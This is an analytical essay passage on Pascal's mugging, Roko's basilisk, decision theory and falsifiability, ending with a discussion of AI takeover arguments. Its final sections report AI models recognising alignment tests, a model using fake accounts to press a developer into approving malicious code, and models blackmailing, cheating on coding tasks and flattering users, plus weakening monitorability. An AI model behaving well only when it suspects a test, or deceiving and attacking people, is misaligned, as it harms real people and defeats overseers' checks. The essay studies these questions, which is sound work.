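A framework can give a stronger reason to think an act is riskier than refraining if it describes how the act would lead to disaster and no equally credible theory describes how refraining would.

### Known odds and invented odds

These objections don't justify ignoring small probabilities that rest on good evidence. A jet engine fails roughly once in several hundred thousand hours of flight, and pilots still train for it. Airlines can count the failures, so the estimate is unlikely to be wrong by a large factor. And with tens of millions of flights a year, a one-in-a-million chance of a crash on each would mean dozens of crashes. People who insure their houses against fire rely on a similar record. Where there is no such record, a well-tested theory may support the estimate instead, as the theory of orbits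 did for asteroid 2024 YR4.

Pascal's estimate of one in 10 quadrillion has no basis of either kind. He could as easily have said one in a trillion or 10⁻⁴⁰. The mugger offers 10¹⁸ days, so his promise would be worth a million days at the first probability and almost nothing at the second.

The two kinds of case are easy to confuse. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal’s mugging* notes that people sometimes use the name for any argument with high stakes, even when the probability is not small. Many real precautions also only slightly reduce a risk that is already substantial. *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, a digest of work by Tarsney, makes this point about efforts to avert catastrophe. For example, a treaty might reduce the chance of a war from 10 percent to 9.9999 percent. The difference is only one in a million, but there may be good evidence for the 10 percent. The treaty's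 supporters still need grounds for thinking it would reduce the risk by that much, and the reduction may be harder to estimate than the risk itself.

A threat from a disputed framework is more like the mugging than the engine failure if its supporters can raise the stakes without learning anything new. The mugger can raise them from 10¹⁸ days to 10³⁰ just by saying so, and the stakes in some arguments about the far future grow by many orders of magnitude if one assumes a longer period of safety. The fear of black holes at the collider was different, because the harm was limited to one planet and astronomers could check some of the theory's consequences. But the probability of disaster if the safety argument was wrong was still largely a guess.

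A well-supported number cannot make up for a guessed one. If people agree on how dangerous an experiment would be under a framework, but reasonable credences in the framework range from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹², their estimates of the overall danger can still differ by a factor of a billion. Describing a worse disaster would not narrow that range. Only evidence about the framework could, such as a successful prediction that its rivals did not make.

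## Does Roko's basilisk give anyone a reason to be afraid?

Nobody has evidence of that kind for the framework behind Roko's basilisk, the imagined threat of punishment by a future superintelligence. The basilisk is supposedly an acausal threat, which works through one agent predicting another without any causal contact between them. A machine that does not exist yet cannot send anyone a demand. People would have to predict what it would do, and it would have to act that way partly because they could predict it.

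### What Roko argued

The argument that Roko posted in July 2010 has five premises:

1. A superintelligence will exist one day.
2. It will want to have existed sooner.
3. It can gain by punishing people who knew that it might exist and did not help, because fear of punishment would have made them help.
4. Prediction links its choice to theirs. They can foresee what it will do, and it can take their foresight into account.
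5. It will carry out the threat.

If all five are true, people who have heard the argument must either help to build the superintelligence or expect to suffer for refusing. Many of them would be dead before it was built, so in the usual version the machine tortures simulated copies of them.

Roko meant this as a criticism of a particular design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had proposed that a superintelligence should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Roko reasoned that such a machine would do so much good that it would aim to start as early as possible. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about the dangers to humanity's survival but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. He concluded that nobody should build a machine with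 this design.

Later accounts often reversed Roko's point. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) gives examples from websites that presented the argument as an appeal for help or money. In the original discussion, another user objected that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks rather than more donations, and Roko answered that he was on the mob's side. Other users rejected Roko's reasoning. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, but later wrote that he had not believed Roko was right about machines of this design.

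A machine that did what humanity would want on reflection would be unlikely to torture people for keeping some of their income. So people who still fear the basilisk usually drop the assumption that it is benevolent. They imagine a machine that has some other goal and wants to exist so that it can pursue that goal.

### Playing against a copy of oneself

Whether any machine could have a reason to behave like this depends on what it means to choose rationally. Philosophers disagree about that, and a version of the prisoner's dilemma shows how. In this game two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, imagine a woman who plays it against a perfect psychological twin in another room. The twin reasons exactly as she does, but neither can affect the other. Her winnings are:

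| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | nothing |
| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, a person should choose the act that will cause the best results. The woman cannot influence her twin, so she treats the chance that the twin cooperates as fixed at some number p. Her expected winnings are then:

Cooperating: 1,000,000 × p

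Defecting: (1,001,000 × p) + (1,000 × (1 − p)) = (1,000,000 × p) + 1,000

Defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000.

Under evidential decision theory, a person should choose the act she would be most pleased to learn she had performed. The woman therefore cooperates, because if she learned that she had cooperated, she could infer that her twin had too and that she would get a million dollars.

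Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory also leads her to cooperate, but for a different reason. It holds that because she and her twin are carrying out the same reasoning, she should choose as if she were settling its result for both of them. Yudkowsky and Soares, who later proposed the related functional decision theory, compare the two players to working calculators on opposite sides of the world. If someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both will show 7336, although neither affects the other.

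The evidential and timeless theories lead to different choices when a correlation has nothing to do with anyone's reasoning. Suppose that a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Under the standard evidential theory, a woman deciding whether to smoke should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares think she should smoke if she enjoys it. The lesion contains no copy or model of her reasoning, and her choice does not determine whether she has it.

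A superintelligence that reasons causally would see that punishing people who failed to help it cannot change when it came into existence. One that reasons evidentially, and already knows that date, would gain no evidence of a better past by punishing them. Roko's argument works only if the machine follows something like timeless decision theory, in a version that leads it to choose a general policy and keep to it after the policy can no longer affect events. The machine could then reason that people who foresaw a policy of punishment would have helped, and that its choice of policy determines what they foresaw.

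Anyone who was certain of being punished for not helping would have an ordinary causal reason to help, so the people under threat need no unusual theory to justify helping. The disputed framework concerns how the machine would reason, and whether human predictions of its behavior depend on its choice.

### Would the machine gain anything?

The simplest objection is that punishment after the fact wastes resources, which Yudkowsky called the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk. The objection is good for anyone who accepts causal decision theory, but it begs the question against anyone who does not. An agent that can keep a promise even when it would gain by breaking it may also be able to carry out a threat even when doing so wastes resources.

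Suppose, then, that the machine does choose its policy in the way the argument requires. It still has to compare costs and benefits. Let c be the cost of punishing people and g the value to the machine of existing sooner. Let d be the difference that a policy of punishment makes to the chance that people help:

d = P(people help, given that it will punish) − P(people help, given that it will not)

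The policy is worthwhile only if d × g is greater than c.

This condition is hard to meet because what people do now has to depend on what the machine actually does in the future. Someone frightened by reading about the basilisk online would have read the same words and felt the same fear even if the eventual superintelligence never hurt anyone. If 3 percent of such readers would help in either case, d is zero and the machine gains nothing by punishing people, however much it wants to exist.

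The machine would benefit most from a successful bluff, in which people believed the threat and helped, and it then did not use any resources to carry the threat out. People could prevent this only if they could tell a machine that would punish them from one that would merely benefit from their fear. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that, as he understood it, nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a target for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried.

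People on LessWrong who take the threat seriously have replied that a person could understand the small part of a superintelligence's reasoning that determines whether it punishes, without having a detailed model of the whole machine. They compare this to chess, where a weak player cannot foresee a much stronger program's moves but can still predict that it will value a queen above a pawn.

It is true that a prediction need not be perfect. If the woman's twin matches her choice with probability q, cooperating has the higher expected value whenever:

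1,000,000 × q > (1,000 × q) + (1,001,000 × (1 − q))

This holds for any q above 50.05 percent, because a weak link is enough when there is a lot to gain. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) likewise argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that programmers who could predict an artificial agent with 90 percent accuracy could create such a dilemma for it.

There still has to be a link between the person's reasoning and the machine's. The weak chess player knows the rules, which explain why a queen is usually worth more. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a superintelligence would weigh a policy of torturing people for what they did before it existed. One worried user argued that if the reasoning is sound, the human and the machine must both arrive at it, so the machine could not discard it, but this assumes that the human has reasoned correctly. A broken calculator that happens to display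 7336 is not linked to a working one, and much the same is true of a person who guesses at a conclusion.

Accepting functional decision theory does not settle the matter either. To use the theory, someone has to specify which things in the world depend on the agent's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out these dependencies from observation and experiment may be the largest open problem in the theory. A person could be certain that the theory was right and still have no grounds for believing that a future machine's decision depends on their anxious thoughts.

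Another reply is that the machine might save resources by punishing people in only a small, randomly chosen fraction of the possible worlds in which it exists. But if it punishes in one world in a thousand, each person faces only a thousandth of the risk, so the machine would have to make the punishment worse to keep the threat as strong.

These arguments don't prove that d is exactly zero, and a machine that placed an enormous value on existing sooner might act on even a minute d. But d could also be negative. The remark about pitchforks was a prediction that fear would lead people to stop the project, in which case a policy of punishment would delay the machine's creation. Someone who argues from a minute d has to show whether it is positive or negative.

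### Refusing to pay

People can also respond to a threat by making it unprofitable. Soares and Fallenstein explain how in a series of stories about blackmail. In one, an artificial agent that trades shares believes there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. He sends the agent a letter asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will not pay. The letter explains this rule.

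An agent that reasons evidentially pays. On receiving the letter, it would rather learn that it had paid, since that would mean there was no scandal. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal, and being the kind of agent that pays is ruinous. Its expected loss, in millions of dollars, is:

(0.996 × 100) + (0.004 × 150) = 100.2

An agent that always refuses receives the letter only when the scandal is real, and its expected loss is 0.004 × 150, or 0.6.

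An agent that reasons causally ignores that letter but gives in to a different scheme. The researcher now has a computer virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day. He is cautious and will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. Once he has released it, paying is cheaper, so a causal agent pays. The researcher can predict this, so he releases the virus. He would not have released it if the agent had a settled policy of refusing.

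Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent should choose the best policy for all the situations it might face and then follow it, even when breaking it looks better in the moment. In a further variation, the researcher has already copied the agent's original program when the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it will refuse blackmail. A causal agent turns this down because rewriting itself cannot change what the copy does. It might even pay up to $49 million to avoid the change. An agent that reasons timelessly accepts because it treats its own choice and the copy's as the same choice. Timeless decision theory therefore makes the basilisk's threat conceivable but also gives an agent a reason to refuse blackmail.

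This objection applies especially to the basilisk, because refusing only requires carrying on as before. But it has several gaps. The researcher in the story leaves the agent alone only because he is cautious. A blackmailer committed to punishing every refusal, whatever he expected in return, would not be deterred. Yudkowsky's answer to such commitments is to make them unprofitable. Suppose two people have $10 to divide, an equal split is fair, and one of them insists on getting $6 or else neither gets anything. The other can agree with a probability slightly below five in six. The greedy player then expects slightly less than $5 and gains nothing by making the demand.

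Some worried people also doubt that they could keep to a policy of refusal, or think they learned about it too late. Others point out that even if they refuse, enough people might give in to make the threat worthwhile. This gives the machine a possible reason to threaten those who would give in. Punishing people who refuse would help only by frightening those who would give in, and they would have to foresee the punishment accurately. That brings back the problem of d.

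Nobody has a formal account of which threats an agent should refuse, and this is the most important gap for theory. One LessWrong user admitted that he could not formally distinguish blackmail from other kinds of bargaining. Another suspected that people wanted a definition that implies resisting blackmail is rational. Soares and Fallenstein say that no fully satisfactory formal version of the reasoning exists. The case for refusing is therefore a strong practical argument, not a theorem. No theorem supports obeying the basilisk either, and only obedience could give a machine a motive to make such threats.

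### What if another machine wants the opposite?

Critics of the basilisk have imagined rival superintelligences, much as Pascal's critics imagined rival gods. Nobody could obey all of them, because one might punish people for not helping it, while another might punish them for having helped the first. A third might punish anyone who gives in to threats, in order to discourage blackmail.

The best answer is that these possibilities are not equally likely. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to want to exist, and people may build one, whereas Pascal's mugger had only his word to support his story. Defenders add that the original basilisk is famous, so it could be a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out.

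The first part of this answer is reasonable, and it makes the basilisk less arbitrary than the mugger's tale. But it supports only the claim that a superintelligence would want to exist, not the much more doubtful claim that it would punish people in order to exist. It also doesn't establish what the machine would want anyone to do. Many different superintelligences are possible, and helping to create one may prevent another from existing.

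One worried user suggested that two slightly different machines might regard each other as the same being, much as a person who loses a single brain cell is still the same person. Another user replied that neither machine would then have much reason to threaten anyone over which of them came to exist. The first user then proposed that machines with inhuman goals might agree among themselves to demand faster progress in AI. They might, but their goals would differ as much from one another's as from ours, and other machines might value human welfare or agree to forbid extortion.

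A more practical difficulty is that people would have to build the machine. The threat works on those who fear that others will build it only if those others try to make a superintelligence that tortures its non-supporters, or make one by accident. Many people would find it harder to agree to build something so unpleasant than to agree not to.

The objection about rival demands is the weakest of those that still apply once someone accepts the decision theory. A defender can always claim, as with Pascal's mugger, that the opposite possibilities do not quite cancel out. The objections about prediction and refusal do not depend on this balance, because they concern whether the machine would have any motive to punish people.

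### Many objections and no agreed refutation

In a long piece on LessWrong, a defender of the basilisk complains that its critics agree that the threat fails but disagree about why. The defender takes this as a sign that the question is still open, and argues that even a 0.1 percent chance of extreme torture would be reason enough to comply, for example by speeding up AI research.

This kind of disagreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The argument fails if any one of its premises is false, so having several objections to it is not a weakness, even if they overlap, as the separate safety arguments for the collider did.

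People also have little evidence for the probabilities they attach to the threat. In one exchange, a worried user thought that responding to the basilisk would almost certainly change the chance of something significant happening by more than one in 1,000. A sceptic put the chance at about one in ten billion, because enough of the user's brain would have to be on record, the machine would have to find it worthwhile to simulate that person, and it would have to choose torture over every other use of the simulation. Neither could point to a measurement or a comparable case, and their figures differ by a factor of ten million. Multiplying either figure by the severity of the punishment leads back to Pascal's mugging.

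The proposed precaution is also dangerous. If people hurried AI development because they feared the basilisk, they might create a superintelligence that nobody could control. That could happen even if timeless decision theory were wrong and the machine did not care what anyone did before it existed.

### Hedging between decision theories

Someone could accept all this and still worry that they have underrated the unusual decision theories. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues give the best argument for taking such theories seriously despite doubting them. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, they argue that an altruist should usually act on evidential decision theory even if she thinks causal decision theory is much more likely to be right.

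Their main example is a choice between boxes. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains either ten doses or none. The altruist may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put the ten doses in box B if she expected the altruist to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Under causal decision theory, the altruist should take both, because that saves one more life whatever is in box B. Under evidential decision theory, the expected numbers of lives are:

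Box B only: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

Both boxes: (0.01 × 11) + (0.99 × 1) = 1.1

So 8.8 lives are at stake if the evidential theory is right and one if the causal theory is right. Suppose the altruist has 1 percent credence in the evidential theory. Weighting the stakes by her credences gives 0.088 lives in favour of taking box B only and 0.99 in favour of taking both. She should take both, unless something makes the evidential stakes at least 11.25 times larger.

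MacAskill and colleagues think that, over the whole future, a vast number of people may reason somewhat as she does and face similar choices. Her decision is evidence about theirs, so their patients' lives also count under the evidential theory, though not under the causal theory, because she cannot influence what the others do. If her taking only box B raises the chance that each of them will do the same by one percentage point, 1,025 such people are enough to make that the better choice.

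The argument depends on several assumptions:

- She is an altruist. If she cared only about her own patients, the others would add nothing to the stakes.
- More people's choices are positively than negatively correlated with hers. If most people tended to do the opposite of what she does, the advice would be reversed.
- She should hedge, giving weight to a theory she thinks is probably wrong when much more is at stake if it is right. The difference in stakes has to be large enough to make up for the difference in her credences.
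- Lives count equally under both theories, so that she can compare the stakes.

The case for hedging is quite persuasive in some examples. Suppose the second box contains only a stick of gum, and box B contains either a million doses or none. Someone who is nearly certain of the causal theory risks only a stick of gum by leaving the gum behind, but if she is wrong about the theory, a million lives may depend on her choice. MacAskill and colleagues still regard it as an open question whether people ought to hedge. A rule for hedging is itself a theory about rational choice, so people can doubt it too, and any rule for handling that doubt is open to the same problem.

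The paper claims that its argument also works for people who are undecided between causal and functional decision theory. There are good reasons to doubt that the argument carries over to the basilisk, and the paper's abstract makes no such claim about threats. A frightened person who applied it to the basilisk could say that timeless decision theory is probably wrong, but that the stakes are so high if it is right that one should act on it.

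Most people who fear the basilisk fear for themselves. The wager also counts other people's similar decisions, but these multiply the stakes only for someone who cares what happens to those people.

For an altruist, the correlation usually favours refusing. Suppose the researcher with the virus has threatened one trading agent and may go on to threaten 999 others that reason exactly as it does. Under causal decision theory, the first agent saves $50 million by paying. Under a theory that takes account of the correlation, refusing means the others will refuse too, so he will not threaten them and each will keep $100 million, almost $100 billion in total. Even with a credence of 1 percent in the second theory, the stakes weighted by credence are about $1 billion for refusing and $50 million for paying.

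The result would be different if the blackmailer punished every refusal, whether or not he expected to gain from it. A decision to refuse would then be evidence of many more punishments, and an altruist who hedged might have to give in. But in Roko's argument, the machine punishes people only because it stands to gain from doing so. Without that motive, there is no reason to expect a superintelligence that tortures people who refuse, any more than one that tortures people who help.

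Hedging also addresses only one of the doubts. Even if a person raised her credence in timeless decision theory from 1 percent to 50 percent, the threat would still require a machine that prefers punishing to bluffing and whose choice her predictions track. If she thinks such a machine has a one in a million chance of existing, assuming the theory is true, the threat has a probability of at most one in two million. Even an altruist who believed in the threat would have more reason to refuse than to help.

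## What if no evidence could count against the threat?

People who still fear the basilisk after hearing these objections often argue that nobody can disprove it. Critics object to it for the same reason, calling the threat unfalsifiable, meaning compatible with every possible observation. Neither argument settles much, because people use "unfalsifiable" for four quite different kinds of claim, and evidence still matters to most of them.

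### What people call unfalsifiable

The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability his test of whether a theory is scientific. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he notes that Einstein's theory of gravity implied that the Sun would bend starlight by a definite amount, and that astronomers photographing the 1919 eclipse could have found that it did not. Alfred Adler's psychology explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority, and Popper could think of no behaviour it would fail to explain, which he considered a weakness. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men felt inferior, so the first needed to prove that he dared commit a crime and the second that he dared attempt a rescue. But Popper meant falsifiability only to separate science from non-science, and he wrote that a non-scientific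 theory may still be important.

Some claims can't be tested by any observation. Bertrand Russell noted in 1921 that the world could have sprung into existence five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories, and no discovery could count for or against this. Few threats are like this, because if people would notice the harm, its occurrence would be evidence. A threat without a date comes closest. For example, the claim that a machine will one day punish us would be confirmed if it happened, but could not be disproved by waiting, however long.

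Russell's better-known example is only a claim that people could not test yet. In his 1952 essay "Is There a God?", he imagined claiming that a china teapot orbits the Sun between the Earth and Mars and is too small for the most powerful telescopes to detect. Nobody could have disproved this in 1952, but a thorough enough search by spacecraft could. Claims of this kind can become testable. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 and feared that nobody would ever detect it, but Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines did in 1956.

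In other cases the claim was testable at first, but its defenders change it whenever someone proposes a test. Carl Sagan tells a story about this in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995). A man says that a fire-breathing dragon lives in his garage. When a visitor sees nothing, he tells her the dragon is invisible. She suggests spreading flour on the floor to catch its footprints, but he says the dragon floats. He also says that an infrared sensor won't detect its fire because the fire gives off no heat, and that paint won't stick to the dragon because it has no body. Sagan asks how such a dragon differs from no dragon at all.

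Adding an assumption to save a theory can be legitimate if it gives people something to look for, which the dragon's owner never does. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's theory, and astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They used this assumption to work out where to point a telescope, and in 1846 they found Neptune there.

The only decisive test of the last kind of claim is the disaster itself. Hitting an old wartime bomb would show for certain whether it still works, but bomb disposal officers can learn a good deal about it from the type of fuse, the state of the metal and what happened with similar bombs. Physicists judged the collider in much the same way, from the survival of dense stars that cosmic rays have long struck with at least as much energy. So there can be strong evidence for or against such a claim, even though the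 final experiment is too dangerous to run.

### Evidence that leaves credence where it was

Probability theory shows exactly when an observation is useless. With T for the claim that the threat is real and E for some piece of evidence:

odds of T after E = odds of T before E × P(E given T) / P(E given not-T)

If E is equally likely whether or not the threat is real, the fraction is 1 and observing E doesn't change the odds. The visitor was certain to find the garage apparently empty whether or not it held an invisible, floating, bodiless dragon, so finding it that way shouldn't change her credence that the dragon exists.

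The case for alarm then depends entirely on that starting credence. Starting credences are easiest to defend when they are based on counted cases. In 1662, the merchant John Graunt used London's parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born there died before the age of six. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts this figure, which anyone with the records could check, with present-day estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Nobody has any records for the dragon, and the garage could as easily hold an invisible griffin or any number of other invisible creatures. Each has the same support, so none can deserve much credence.

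Evidence can count at least a little against most real threats. Suppose a hidden danger would pass a safety check 90 percent of the time, a harmless thing would always pass, and an inspector starts with a 10 percent credence in the danger, or odds of 1 to 9. One pass changes the odds to 0.9 to 9, or 1 to 10, which lowers her credence only slightly, to about 9.1 percent.

A failure would have moved her all the way to certainty, since harmless things never fail. Before the check, she should put the chance of a failure at 1 percent. The two possible results balance:

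(0.99 × 9.09%) + (0.01 × 100%) = 10%

For any test, if one result would raise a person's credence in the threat, the opposite result has to lower it. Someone who would treat a failed check as proof of danger therefore has to count a passed one as evidence against it, although that evidence may be very weak.

How strongly a run of passes counts as evidence against danger depends on why a danger would pass. In one version of the example, it passes by luck each time, independently of the other passes. In another, the inspector splits the 10 percent probability of danger equally between a cunning danger that always passes and a clumsy one that passes 80 percent of the time.

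| Passes in a row | Every pass is luck | Half cunning, half clumsy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 5.8% |
| 50 | 0.06% | 5.3% |

In the right-hand column, fifty passes have all but ruled out the clumsy danger. She will learn nothing from further passes of the same check, so she needs a different one. But a colleague who began with the same beliefs, and now explains the passes by saying that the danger must be cunning, cannot keep his original credence of 10 percent. He is left with the cunning version only because the clumsy one failed, and he should have given up nearly half of his credence along with it. If he had believed only in the cunning version from the start, the passes would not have lowered his credence, but he would have had to predict that no such check would ever find anything.

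### Who has to prove it?

Russell introduced the teapot to argue that the burden of proof lies with believers. He complained that they often spoke as though sceptics had to disprove a doctrine. Nobody can disprove the teapot, but it would still be nonsense to scold people for doubting it.

Someone who fears a disaster can reply to the sceptic, "You can't prove that it won't happen, and I can't prove that it will, so we are even." The two statements are equally worthless as evidence, since both hold for nearly any claim about the future. But in some other uses, one is weaker than the other.

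When neither side has proof, disbelief is more reasonable than belief whenever the threat is specific. "A teapot orbits between the Earth and Mars" describes one arrangement out of a vast number, and its denial covers all the others, so the denial is more likely even without a survey of space. A sceptic who reasons this way should admit that the doubt comes from how unlikely the claim was to begin with, not from any observation.

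"You can't prove it will happen" is a worse guide to action than "you can't disprove it," because requiring proof before any precaution means waiting for near certainty, which hardly any warning could offer in time. But "you can't disprove it" requires no evidence, so it would justify precautions even against imaginary creatures such as griffins.

Courts and regulators assign the burden of proof for practical reasons. A criminal court makes the prosecution prove guilt because convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty, and a medicines agency makes the manufacturer show that a drug is safe because the manufacturer profits from it and can run the trials. Neither rule implies that most defendants are innocent or that most new drugs are poisonous. A community can reasonably require whoever builds a dangerous machine to produce the evidence of safety, but it still has to judge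 how dangerous the machine is.

### Can anyone test the case for AI takeover?

Arguments about AI takeover raise all of these questions. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI trained by anything like present methods will end up with strange goals of its own, and that once it is much more capable than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, answered that the theory makes no testable predictions about today's systems, which makes it "functionally unfalsifiable". The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and their essay opens by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world.

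Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book discounts the evidence there is. Millions of people use AI models every day and hardly ever catch one plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained the models to sound friendly, so friendly words reveal little about their goals, and that most of the goals that could produce such behaviour would turn out badly in a far more powerful system. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. A poisoner might also bring cookies, and one could even argue that most possible motives for sharing food are not generous.

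The cookie comparison exposes a real weakness. Listing possible goals doesn't show how probable they are, so someone still has to show which goals training makes likely. But the cookies seem harmless mainly because people have eaten a great many of them and almost nobody has died. The starting probability of a poisoner is therefore tiny, and a friendly smile doesn't change that. Superintelligence has no such record, and the two sides dispute the starting probability itself.

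The argument for takeover is also several claims, and people can test some of them much better than others:

| Premise | What could test it before a disaster |
|---|---|
| AI will come to exceed people at most tasks | Measuring what each new model can do |
| Training produces goals that nobody intended | Studying the behaviour and inner workings of present models |
| Methods that control weaker models fail on stronger ones | Trying the same method on successive models |
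| An AI with unintended goals would seize control, and succeed | Partial tests only; the full test is the disaster |

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer observations for the second premise. An online appendix to the book lists models that attempted blackmail in tests, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users or fed their delusions, and in one case praised Hitler. They take this as a sign of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues object that every item is recognisably human, and so supports a theory of human drives instead. They are right that the list does not single out alien motives. But people have lied, cheated, conspired and killed, so hardly any misbehaviour could count against a theory of human drives either. That theory also offers limited comfort, since a very powerful agent with human failings could still be dangerous.

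Barnett and colleagues have a better argument about how training works. The book relies on an analogy with evolution, which selected people for having offspring but produced people who also enjoy ice cream. They point out that evolution could act only on genes, which contain nothing of what a person learns in life, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They liken gradient descent to upbringing, since a child raised where everyone thinks charging interest is immoral will very probably grow up to think so too. If this is correct, developers should mostly get the behaviour they train for, even in situations unlike the training. This prediction can be tested, and a pattern of surprising behaviour would count against it.

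The dispute centres on the third premise. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, engineers can test their ideas only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and those ideas must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues doubt that a sharp line separates the two. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but too weak to conquer the world. They expect AI to spend a long time at similar intermediate levels, where people can notice and correct faults. They cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, during which OpenAI made its models much more controllable by releasing them and fixing the problems it observed.

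A gradual rise would give people more chances to learn. Defenders of the book answer that nobody doubted success with weaker models, and that the important step is the one after which nobody can correct a mistake. A long run of successful patches is consistent with both positions, so it is of little help in deciding between them. It is evidence against the view that control would fail earlier.

Evidence can test a claim against one rival and not another. Decades ago, some people predicted that AI would become general and act on its own, while others thought this impossible. The predictions could have failed, but they have done well. If the people who made them are instead compared with optimists who expected equally capable AI and a happy ending, the same record doesn't favor either side, because a prediction that AI will turn out fine is as hard to refute in advance as a prediction that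 it will kill us.

A forecast is easier to prove wrong if it includes dates. The book gives none, and its main claim applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has AI overtaking the best human programmers in March 2027 and, in the darker of its two endings, killing almost everyone in 2030. *AI 2027* presents this as one plausible course of events, so a missed date would discredit the timetable more than the underlying fear. Still, someone who keeps pushing back the date of the same predicted disaster should lose some confidence each time, as the inspector does.

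Barnett and colleagues go too far when they liken the book's method to theology, because much of what it depends on can be studied. They have a better case that the method doesn't support near certainty. If the decisive observations are missing, both the people who put the danger at 95 percent and those who put it at one in a million lack them.

### When a model suspects that it is being tested

AI models can increasingly tell when someone is checking their behaviour, which makes good behaviour less useful as evidence. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

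Suppose that a model with bad goals would behave well whenever it suspected a test and badly otherwise, and that it would suspect a test 96 percent of the times it was tested. Someone who began with a 10 percent credence that the model had bad goals would lower it only to 9.6 percent after a clean result. If the model suspected every test, a clean result would not change that credence at all. Nobody has shown that any current model behaves like this, and a model that suspects a test may behave well simply because it usually behaves well.

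Researchers can find out by measuring how much the suspicion changes what a model does. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic examined the inner workings of Mythos 5.2 during audits and found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of them. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. Anthropic published little about whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, or by how much. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far to discount the good results, but experiments could fill that gap.

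Optimists may also explain away bad behaviour. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at AISI, an earlier model called Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In its written reasoning, the model often treated its targets as part of a simulation, so an optimist could dismiss the episode by arguing that the model thought nobody would get hurt.

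In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test to examine this excuse. They found that the model gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people were simulated, and that it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar but less marked results. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, because otherwise people could take good conduct as confirmation that a model is safe and dismiss bad conduct as a reaction to being tested, so no result could count against the model's safety.

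Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or the models' awareness of being tested explains this. Good test results are expected under either explanation, so more of them won't show which is right, but tests that a model can't recognise might.

Developers also commonly monitor models at work, using one AI model to read another's actions and written reasoning and block anything harmful. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A danger that people could detect this year may become harder to detect next year, even if it is just as likely.

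Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment across its models' behaviour is very unlikely, but acknowledges that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk of catastrophe was probably low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it removed nothing.

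Their main reason for agreeing was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This is better evidence than good behavior in a test because it does not depend on the models' goals. It is not conclusive, since a model might hide some of its abilities, and it weakens as models become more capable.

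## What separates a thought experiment from a practical danger?

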